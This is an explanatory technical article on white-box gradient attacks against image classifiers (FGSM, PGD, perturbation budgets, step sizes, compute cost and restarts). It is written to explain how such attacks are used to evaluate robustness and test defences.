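# White-box adversarial attacks: how input gradients are used and what they cost

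## What a white-box attack is and why evaluators assume one

A white-box adversarial attack uses knowledge of a machine-learning model's internals to make it err. The attacker uses the model's architecture and parameters to calculate how the model's error would change with each number in an input, then changes those numbers slightly to increase the error. In photographs, the changes are often too small for a person to notice. The attack does not alter the trained model. Specialists call it an evasion attack, to distinguish it from a poisoning attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

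Many would-be attackers don't have white-box access to the model they want to fool. The model's developers and the people they ask to test it do, and they use white-box attacks mainly to estimate how badly the model can fail when an attacker knows everything about it.

### Classifiers, logits and loss

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its input, x, is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, which multiply them by weights, add them up along with constants, and apply simple non-linear functions. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, θ, and the arrangement of the layers and their connections is its architecture. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit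 is the predicted label.

The loss is a single number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is calculated by exponentiating every logit, dividing each result by their sum so that the shares add up to 1, and taking the negative logarithm of the true class's share. Suppose a picture of a cat produces the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. The share for cat is about 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. The margin, meaning the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, is 2. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and −1, the loss rises to 0.99, the margin falls to −0.5, and the predicted label changes to dog.

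Training adjusts θ to lower this loss on fixed images. An attacker instead keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss. To choose those changes, the attacker uses the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in x.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Take an image x with true label y, and a classifier f that labels it correctly. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ for which

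‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Here δ is the perturbation, a list of changes with one entry for each number in x. The norm ‖δ‖ measures its size, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The altered image must also be valid, with every value between 0 and 1.

The definition assumes that ε is small enough for y to remain the right answer everywhere within the budget, because the formula doesn't take into account what the altered picture shows. With no limit, an attacker could paint a dog over the cat, and a classifier that returned "dog" would be correct.

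Most work on images uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change in δ, ignoring its sign. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the standard ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by up to eight levels. A red value of 100, for example, may end anywhere from 92 to 108. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and all of them may change at once.

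An ℓ2 budget instead limits the perturbation's overall length, commonly to 0.5 on the same images. An attacker could use all of it on one colour value, shifting it by half the full range, or spread it evenly, shifting each value by a little over two levels. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. Readers therefore can't interpret robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, without knowing the norm, the budget and the attack.

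Attackers may also differ in the error they want. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it assign a particular wrong label t, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review, calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a targeted attack is at least as hard as an untargeted one at the same budget. Robust accuracy normally counts any wrong label as an error.

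### What the attacker knows

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which separates three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, for instance, or have data resembling the training set.

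Vassilev and colleagues also count someone who knows the model and its parameters but lacks the training data as a grey-box attacker. For evasion attacks, however, they define the white-box setting by knowledge of the architecture and parameters alone. The second definition fits gradient attacks better, because an attacker can compute the input gradient exactly from the architecture and parameters, without the training data. Someone who downloads a published model is a white-box attacker in this sense, even if the developer never released any training images.

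On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a public draft of a new edition of the taxonomy. The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The announcement keeps attacker knowledge as a dimension of the classification and mentions no change to the three levels. The March 2025 definitions are still the final version.

Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks involve very strong assumptions, and they call black-box attacks the most practical. Their main reason for studying white-box attacks anyway is to test a system against worst-case adversaries and to evaluate possible defences. Someone who knows everything about a model can run any attack open to someone who knows less, so at a fixed budget the best possible white-box attack does at least as much damage as the best possible black-box one. A white-box evaluator also knows about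 any defence. If a developer adds a filter that cleans up images before classification, the evaluator designs the attack around it, which makes the attack adaptive.

However, a white-box attack is the worst case only in what the attacker knows, and only within the chosen perturbation budget. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Such changes can easily exceed a small ℓ∞ budget, so a model that withstands every perturbation of up to 8/255 may still fail on a cropped logo.

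### From spam filters to gradient attacks

Spam filters were among the first targets. Vassilev and colleagues mention a theoretical forerunner from 1988, but the work that led to present attacks began in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that linear spam filters had adversarial examples. A linear filter gives each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, a fixed weight and adds up the weights, so anyone who knows them can see which words to insert. A neural network has no fixed weight for each input, because the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. The attacker can instead use the gradient as a set of weights that holds near the current input, and recompute it after each change.

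Two groups arrived at this idea independently in 2013. One of them, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), studied malware in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted to a public archive four years later. Their classifier gives each file a score g(x), which is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file, repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers g, and returns to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step goes beyond a maximum distance from the original. The later PGD attack has the same structure.

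They tested this on PDF files, which the classifier represented by counts of about 100 keywords. Deleting objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords and measured distance by the number added. This distance reflected what an attacker could do to a real file, whereas an image norm would have made little sense. When the detection threshold was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got malicious files past a linear support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) almost every time.

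The other group worked on deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the nearest image that would receive a chosen wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out their method: minimise the squared ℓ2 distance between the original x and the altered image x′, subject to the classifier giving x′ the label l. Since that problem is hard to solve directly, they minimised

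c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l)

and searched for the constant c that produced the closest adversarial image. The loss in this formula measures how far the network is from the wrong label l, so lowering it pushes the image towards the error. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that works from gradients.

Biggio and colleagues fixed a budget and looked for the most damaging input within it, whereas Szegedy and colleagues fixed the damage and looked for the smallest change that would cause it. The two formulations are related because an evaluator who knew the true smallest change for every test image could compute robust accuracy at any ε by counting the correctly classified images whose smallest change is larger than ε. Fixed budgets are convenient for comparing models at one agreed setting, but smallest distances give more information about each image.

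*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that on some datasets, including the large photograph collection ImageNet, the human eye could not distinguish Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial images from the originals.

### Why a defence should not rest on secret parameters

Both of the 2013 papers contain evidence against relying on secret parameters as a defence, even if the strongest attacks need those parameters. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same adversarial example often fools networks with different architectures, or networks trained on different subsets of the data. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and send the result to the real target.

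Biggio and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses by computing attacks on a substitute model instead of the target. Their limited-knowledge attacker knew the type of classifier and the features it used, but not its parameters or training data. To train the substitute, the attacker had 100 sample files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, and labeled them by querying the target. Attacks computed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than attacks computed on the target. The experiment was small and used simple classifiers, so the exact gap shouldn't be assumed to hold for large modern networks, but it shows that hiding a model's parameters can provide little protection. Vassilev and colleagues add that attackers can do without a substitute, since recent query methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries.

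Relying on secrecy is also fragile because leaked parameters are much harder to replace than a leaked password. The company has to train a new model, and because adversarial examples transfer between models, those computed on the old one may well work on its replacement.

Secrecy still helps, because attackers need more time and queries, and a service can limit queries or watch for suspicious ones. But these protections are separate from the model, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the model itself is robust has to remove them first, and white-box access does that.

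### What a failed attack leaves open

An image is robust at a given budget only if no perturbation within the budget changes its label. An attack searches for such a perturbation. If it finds one, the image is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by feeding the altered image to the model. If it finds none, either none exists or the search missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack can lower, and true robust accuracy is no higher than the lowest figure any valid attack has produced.

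An evaluator cannot test every possible change to an image. At a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole levels, so one picture has as many as 17 to the power 3,072 altered versions, a number with 3,780 digits. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Szegedy and colleagues found random sampling near an image to be an inefficient way to find adversarial examples, because they are sparse in so many dimensions. A developer who adds random noise to a thousand images and sees no errors has therefore learned very little about how the model would handle attacks on those images.

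Gradient attacks search far more efficiently, but they can stall. In Biggio and colleagues' first round of PDF experiments, neural networks seemed much more robust than support vector machines. This was because the networks' score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a term to the objective that pulled the altered file towards regions where legitimate files are common. This gave the search a direction to follow even where the score was flat, and the same networks lost most of their apparent advantage.

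Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences by designing a separate attack for each. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, can rule out adversarial examples for a given image. Without one, how strongly a failed attack supports a defence depends on how hard and how competently the evaluator searched.

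## Computing the input gradient and taking attack steps

A gradient attack repeatedly computes the input gradient at the current image, then changes the image slightly in a direction that raises the loss. The number of repetitions largely determines how thoroughly the attack searches and how much computation it uses.

### From the loss back to the pixels

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training neural networks, also computes the input gradient. The forward pass runs the network from the input to the loss and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to find how the loss would change with each intermediate result. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the same backward pass can compute derivatives with respect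 to both the weights and the inputs.

Consider a single layer. It takes a list of numbers h from the layer before, computes z = Wh + c from its weights W and constants c, and applies a non-linear function to z. By the time the backward pass arrives, it has already worked out r, the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in z. From r it can compute two products:

gradient for the layer's weights: r hᵀ

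gradient for the layer's input: Wᵀ r

Training uses r hᵀ to update the weights. It also uses Wᵀr to pass the derivative back, since multiplying Wᵀr by the slope of the previous layer's non-linear function gives that layer's r. In the first layer, h is the image, so Wᵀr is the input gradient, which training doesn't need and doesn't compute. An attack holds the parameters fixed, so it computes Wᵀr at every layer and doesn't need r hᵀ.

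Logistic regression, in effect a one-layer network with two classes, is small enough to work by hand. With weights w = (2, −1), no bias term, and an input x = (0.5, 0.4) from the positive class, the score is s = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. The model predicts the positive class when s is above zero. The score here is also the margin, and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), or about 0.44. The derivative of the loss with respect to s is −1/(1 + e^s), about −0.354. Multiplying this derivative by x gives the parameter gradient, (−0.177, −0.142), and multiplying it by w gives the input gradient, (−0.709, 0.354).

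A training step would increase both weights because it moves against the weight gradient. An attack step moves along the input gradient, so it would decrease the first input and increase the second.

### What one gradient costs

Most of the operations in a forward pass go into computing Wh. Computing Wᵀr uses the same matrix and takes about as many operations. Computing r hᵀ also takes about as many. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) gives the same leading operation count for a layer's forward pass and for passing the derivative back through it. An attack step computes the loss and passes the derivative back to the input, so it takes about as many operations as two forward passes. A training step also computes r hᵀ, which brings the total to about three.

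In an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla counted the operations in each layer and found that a training step's backward pass takes about twice as many as its forward pass in deep networks with large batches. In the first layer the ratio is one to one, because training doesn't compute the gradient with respect to the image. An attack needs that gradient, so it can't skip that work. Their measurements on real networks came close to the predicted ratio, although they warn that their profiling software miscounted some operations. *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) reports the same factor of two for convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use.

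Computing only the input gradient saves less time than the operation counts predict. In *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, Bhatia and Dangel (2024) timed one forward and one backward pass on a graphics card with 48 GiB of memory, using 64 images of 224 × 224 pixels. For ResNet-101, a widely used image network, the two passes took 0.45 seconds with gradients for all the parameters and 0.37 seconds with only the input gradient. The attack step therefore took 82% as long as the training step, while the operation counts predict 67%. For the eight other image networks they compared, it took 77% to 92% as long. Part of the gap probably comes from operations such as normalisation, which take time despite involving little arithmetic. An attack step can be expected to take about a fifth less time than a training step, but only if the software skips the parameter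 gradients.

Computing gradients also takes more memory. Without gradients, the computer can discard each layer's output (its activations) once the next layer has used it, but it must keep most of these outputs if it will run a backward pass. Bhatia and Dangel showed the difference on an artificial network in which every layer's output took up 512 MiB. Memory grew by that amount with each added layer when they computed parameter gradients, but stopped growing after the first few layers when they computed no gradients.

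An attack should need less memory than training, because Wᵀr depends on the weights and not on h. PyTorch, the software library they tested, kept h for convolutional layers anyway. ResNet-101 used 7.83 GiB for the batch of 64 whether they requested every parameter gradient or only the input gradient. After they replaced the convolutional layers and the ReLUs (functions that turn negative numbers into zero) with versions that store only what the backward pass will use, the input-gradient case fell to 5.24 GiB. The savings were larger with networks in evaluation mode, the usual setting for testing a finished model. EfficientNetV2-L, for example, went from 26.81 to 10.45 GiB. Run time barely changed. Memory limits how many images an evaluator can attack at once, but not the number of steps, since the computer can free the stored activations after each step.

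### Why not measure the slope directly

An evaluator could also estimate the input gradient without a backward pass, by changing one input value at a time and seeing how the loss responds. This is the method of finite differences. For a small change η to value i,

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + ηeᵢ) − L(x)] / η,

where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. The estimate needs one forward pass for the unchanged image and one for each value in it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the whole gradient takes 3,073 forward passes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and takes 150,529. Backpropagation does the same job for the price of about two, which makes it roughly 1,500 times cheaper on the small image and 75,000 times cheaper on the large one.

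A gradient can be computed with at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function, however many variables there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a review, calls this the cheap gradient principle. Baydin and colleagues put the constant below 6 in theory and typically between 2 and 3. They also timed gradient calculations for a formula from fluid physics. As the number of variables rose from 8 to 50, backpropagation continued to take about twice as long as evaluating the formula itself, while finite differences went from 7 times as long to 29 times.

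The saving in computation depends on working backwards from a single number. The computer could instead apply the chain rule forwards from the input, but each run would give the derivative for only one input value, so it would need one run per value.

Finite differences are also less accurate than a backward pass. If η is large, the estimate is off because the loss is not linear between the two points. If η is very small, the two losses agree in almost all their digits, so rounding errors outweigh their difference. Black-box attackers, who cannot run a backward pass, accept a rougher estimate to reduce the number of evaluations.

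### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turns one gradient into an attack. It treats the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the input near x. Writing g for the input gradient, the first-order expansion is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

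Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ may take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. This gives

δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The attack ignores how large each gᵢ is. A pixel value with a tiny effect on the loss moves as far as one with a big effect, because the ℓ∞ norm charges nothing extra for moving it.

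In the logistic example, the input gradient is (−0.709, 0.354), so its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.25, FGSM moves the input from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.25, 0.65). The new score is 2 × 0.25 − 0.65 = −0.15, so the model now predicts the wrong class. The score has fallen by 0.75, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For logistic regression, FGSM finds the point within the budget with the highest loss, because the score is a linear function of the input and the loss always rises as the score falls.

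An ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the perturbation, so the best step is in the direction of the gradient itself, with δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂. With the same ε of 0.25, this step moves the input to about (0.276, 0.512) and leaves the score at about 0.04, so the prediction doesn't change. The ℓ2 region fits inside the ℓ∞ region of the same ε, and in this case the point that fools the model lies in a corner of the ℓ∞ region, outside the ℓ2 region.

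Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested FGSM on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of those altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. A deeper network, for which the method is only an approximation, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. This ε is large, since it lets each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, but they pointed out that MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and stay readable under changes of that size.

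### When one step is not enough

FGSM uses the gradient at x to choose a point at the edge of the budget. If the slope changes along the way, the attack can overshoot. Suppose a and b are the changes to two input values, each limited to between −1 and 1, and the margin of a two-class model is

m = 0.45 − 0.5a + 1.5 · max(0, a − 0.4) − 0.4b.

The model errs when m falls below zero. Increasing a lowers the margin until a reaches 0.4, after which the third term makes the margin rise again. Networks built from ReLUs have bends like this throughout, because each ReLU adds one where its input crosses zero.

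At the starting point (0, 0), the margin falls as either value increases, so FGSM with ε = 1 moves to (1, 1). The first-order expansion predicts a margin of −0.45 there. The actual margin is 0.45 − 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.45, the same as at the start, so the attack fails.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one. With steps of 0.25, it proceeds as follows.

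| Step | Point (a, b) | Margin | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.45 | raise a, raise b |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.225 | raise a, raise b |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 | lower a, raise b |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.025 | raise a, raise b |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | −0.05 | lower a, raise b |

After the second step, a has passed the bend, so the new gradient reverses the direction of a while b keeps moving in its original direction. The attack succeeds on the fourth step. PGD finds an error that FGSM missed, but it uses the equivalent of eight forward passes, compared with two for FGSM. Both attacks need one more forward pass to check the final label.

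Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest allowed point. The attack climbs the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name, which refers to minimising the negative of the loss.

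Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. If the attack in the table took a fifth step, b would go from 1 to 1.25 and the projection would return it to 1. For the ℓ2 version, Mądry and colleagues replace the sign with the gradient divided by its length, so that every step has length α. If the length of the whole perturbation then exceeds ε, the projection multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂.

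The allowed region has to stay centred on the original image. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) prints the update with the region centred on the current image xᵗ. This is presumably a notation error, but code that followed it literally would let each step move up to ε from the current image, and the total perturbation would grow past ε.

On real networks, PGD's advantage over FGSM can be large. Mądry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 8/255. A network with ordinary training kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. A network they trained on adversarial examples kept 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. An evaluator using only FGSM would have overstated the second network's robustness by at least ten percentage points. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Belyaeva,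 Chung and Finalyson from a 2018 course that Mądry taught, discourages using FGSM at all, in attack or defence.

### Choosing the step size

PGD's steps must be large enough or numerous enough to reach the perturbation limit ε. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.1, which is only a third of the limit when ε = 0.3. In the worked example, four steps of 0.1 would reach only (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is still 0.09.

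This mistake appears in published work. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) follows up an earlier result in which PGD had seemed weaker than FGSM against cybersecurity classifiers, even though PGD refines FGSM. The cause was a step size of 0.01. PGD grew steadily stronger as the researchers raised the step size, and it overtook FGSM at 0.05 and above. The same arithmetic applies to images, although the researchers describe the problem as specific to normalised tabular data. They recommend setting α to ε divided by the number of steps. This is only just enough, because a value that starts from the original can reach the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction.

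Mądry and colleagues allowed more total movement. For 100-step attacks, they set α to 2.5ε/100, so the steps add up to 2.5ε. The allowed range for each value is 2ε wide, so the attack can cross it from any starting point with some movement left. Their strongest CIFAR-10 attack used 20 steps of ε/4, which add up to 5ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses the same numbers and describes them as consistent with common protocols.

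Steps can also be too long. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, compares step sizes for a ten-step attack. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attack fooled the detectors 64.8% of the time with a step of 0.01, 57.6% with 0.03, and 40.1% with 0.05. A step of 0.03 is nearly as long as the budget and 0.05 is longer, so the attack mostly jumps between the edges of the region. When the researchers doubled ε, 0.03 became the best choice. They computed these attacks on a group of detectors and tested them on one left out of the group, so the best values for a direct white-box attack may differ. But the results suggest that the step size α should scale with ε, and that an evaluator who changes the budget should choose α again.

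An attack can get stuck even with a sensible fixed step size. In the worked example, the fifth step leads to (0.25, 1), with a margin of −0.075, and the sixth leads back to (0.5, 1). The attack then alternates between these two points and never reaches the minimum margin of −0.15, at (0.4, 1). If the starting margin were 0.55 instead of 0.45, the attack would follow the same path but alternate between margins of 0.05 and 0.025. It would find no adversarial example, although (0.4, 1) is one, with a margin of −0.05. Halving the step size to 0.125 at (0.5, 1) would take the attack to (0.375, 1), where the margin is about −0.04. Some stronger attacks shorten the step automatically for this reason. With plain PGD, the evaluator can try more than one step size, as *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) does with ε/4 and ε/10.

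### How many steps, and when to stop

An attack with T steps takes about 2T forward passes per image. Most successful attacks need few steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended network for ImageNet photographs with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4, and the median image fooled the network after three steps. PGD also needed few steps for most of the images on which it could fool defended networks. Some images took thousands of steps, however, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will, so experts have long recommended 1,000 steps or more for a careful evaluation. Doldo and colleagues say that the number of passes in one such evaluation on the ImageNet test set is comparable to the number in 100 epochs of training, or 100 runs through all the training images.

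Much of this computation is unnecessary because an evaluator can stop attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. Checking for this adds almost no computation, since each step's forward pass already produces the prediction for the current point. Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries did not check and ran all T steps regardless.

PGD with a fixed step chooses its next point from the current point alone, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop and never succeed. To save steps on images that resist the attack, one version of PGD stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops when one recurs. It gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run with up to 96% fewer steps, depending on the model, and the reduction is larger on ImageNet than on smaller images. This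 method requires a deterministic model and an attack without momentum (a running average of past steps). It also misses the same adversarial examples as plain PGD. In the example with a starting margin of 0.55, it would stop early and correctly report that this attack fails, but it would not find the adversarial example at (0.4, 1).

Whether an attack is reported as successful can also depend on which point it returns. With a starting margin of 0.51, the same two-point cycle would alternate between 0.01 and −0.015, and code that returned only its final point would report success after an odd number of steps and failure after an even number. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 attack implementations in *AttackBench* and note that many existing ones return the last point, which isn't necessarily the best. Their framework records the best point each attack visits. It also limits the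 number of forward and backward passes, since one "iteration" can include several passes if the attack restarts or tunes its own settings.

### Random starts and restarts

The margin in the worked example has a single lowest point. A deep network's loss usually has many local maxima within the budget, and where PGD ends up depends on where it begins. Evaluators therefore often start from a random point in the allowed region instead of the original image. They may also restart the attack several times and count an image as robust only if it survives every run. A random start adds almost nothing to the cost, but R restarts multiply it by R, and so does trying several step sizes. The total per image is about

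2 × steps × restarts × step sizes.

The main evaluation in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* uses 10 steps, 5 restarts and 2 step sizes, which takes about 200 forward passes per image. Stopping early can bring the actual number well below 200.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They ran PGD 20 times from random points around the same image and saw the loss climb in much the same way each time, then level off after a few steps. For five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they used 100,000 restarts. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The attack had reached many separate peaks of nearly the same height. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the region, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them.

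From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much higher peaks than PGD does, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely reach. Ten images are also a small sample, and similar losses do not guarantee the same label. If an image's final losses cluster near the point where the prediction changes, the attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next.

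Their MNIST results show this. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained network at ε = 0.3 and the approximate computation per image, calculated from the number of steps and restarts.

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Cost in forward passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 80 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 200 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 90.4% |
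| PGD | 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 89.3% |

Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered the accuracy by 1.4 points and took 120 extra forward passes per image. Increasing the number of restarts from 1 to 20, with 40 steps each, lowered it by 2.8 points but took 1,520 extra passes. On this network, adding steps first was more efficient, but restarts still found errors that longer runs had missed.

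Whether extra restarts are needed depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* compares ten-step attacks with one and five restarts on 20 image encoders. The two settings ranked the encoders almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.97. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise finds that three random starts raised attack success rates but did not change the comparison between two types of network. One start may therefore be enough to decide which of two similar models is more robust. An evaluator who wants to publish a robust accuracy figure needs the restarts and should keep the worst result for each image, because averaging over runs overstates robustness when only some of the runs succeed.

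## Why small steps along the gradient disrupt learned features

At a budget of 8/255, random noise seldom changes an image classifier's answer, but a few gradient steps usually do. The oldest explanation for this difference assumes only a linear score and many inputs, while later ones depend on what a network learns from its training data.

### Many small changes in one direction

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy) attributes the effect of small gradient steps to linearity. FGSM shifts a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, because the changes to all the inputs push the score the same way. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the shift is εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε.

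A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the aligned change moves the score by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The total averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The ratio between the two is √3,072, or about 55, so the effect of random noise would have to be 55 standard deviations from its average to match the attack's. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the ratio is about 388. For the same reason, training on noisy images gives little protection. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained MNIST networks on images with random noise as large as the FGSM budget, FGSM still fooled them on 86% to 90% of test images, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

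For deep networks, the linear account assumes that the slope stays roughly constant within the budget. PGD's large advantage over FGSM already casts doubt on this, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it more directly. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. An image and its FGSM version would share a region if the linear account were literally true, but they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The network could still be roughly linear along that path, because neighbouring regions can have similar slopes. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers haven't proved more robust.

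The linear account also takes the weights as given. It explains why many small weights are dangerous together, but not why training produces them.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

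E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful on ordinary data but fails the second condition, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class. The linear score above could be such a feature. If its average agreement with the label is 0.5, an aligned perturbation lowers it by 0.96, to −0.46 (ignoring the limits on pixel values).

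Ordinary training doesn't penalize the use of non-robust features. Consider an input with two measurements. The first averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second predicts the class better because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero, versus one for the first. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 40x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the input by a distance of 0.2 can reverse the second measurement and cut the accuracy to about 9%. A classifier that used only the first measurement would be right 84% of the time without an attack and 79% with one. This is a small case of a model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, in which robust training reduces the classifier's sensitivity to measurements like the second.

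To look for such features in real images, they built two kinds of dataset from CIFAR-10. The first was supposed to contain only robust features. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted it by gradient descent until both images produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Since the starting image had nothing to do with this label, only features that the robust network used should have predicted it. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

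They trained new networks on both datasets in the ordinary way and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, with and without ℓ2 attacks.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

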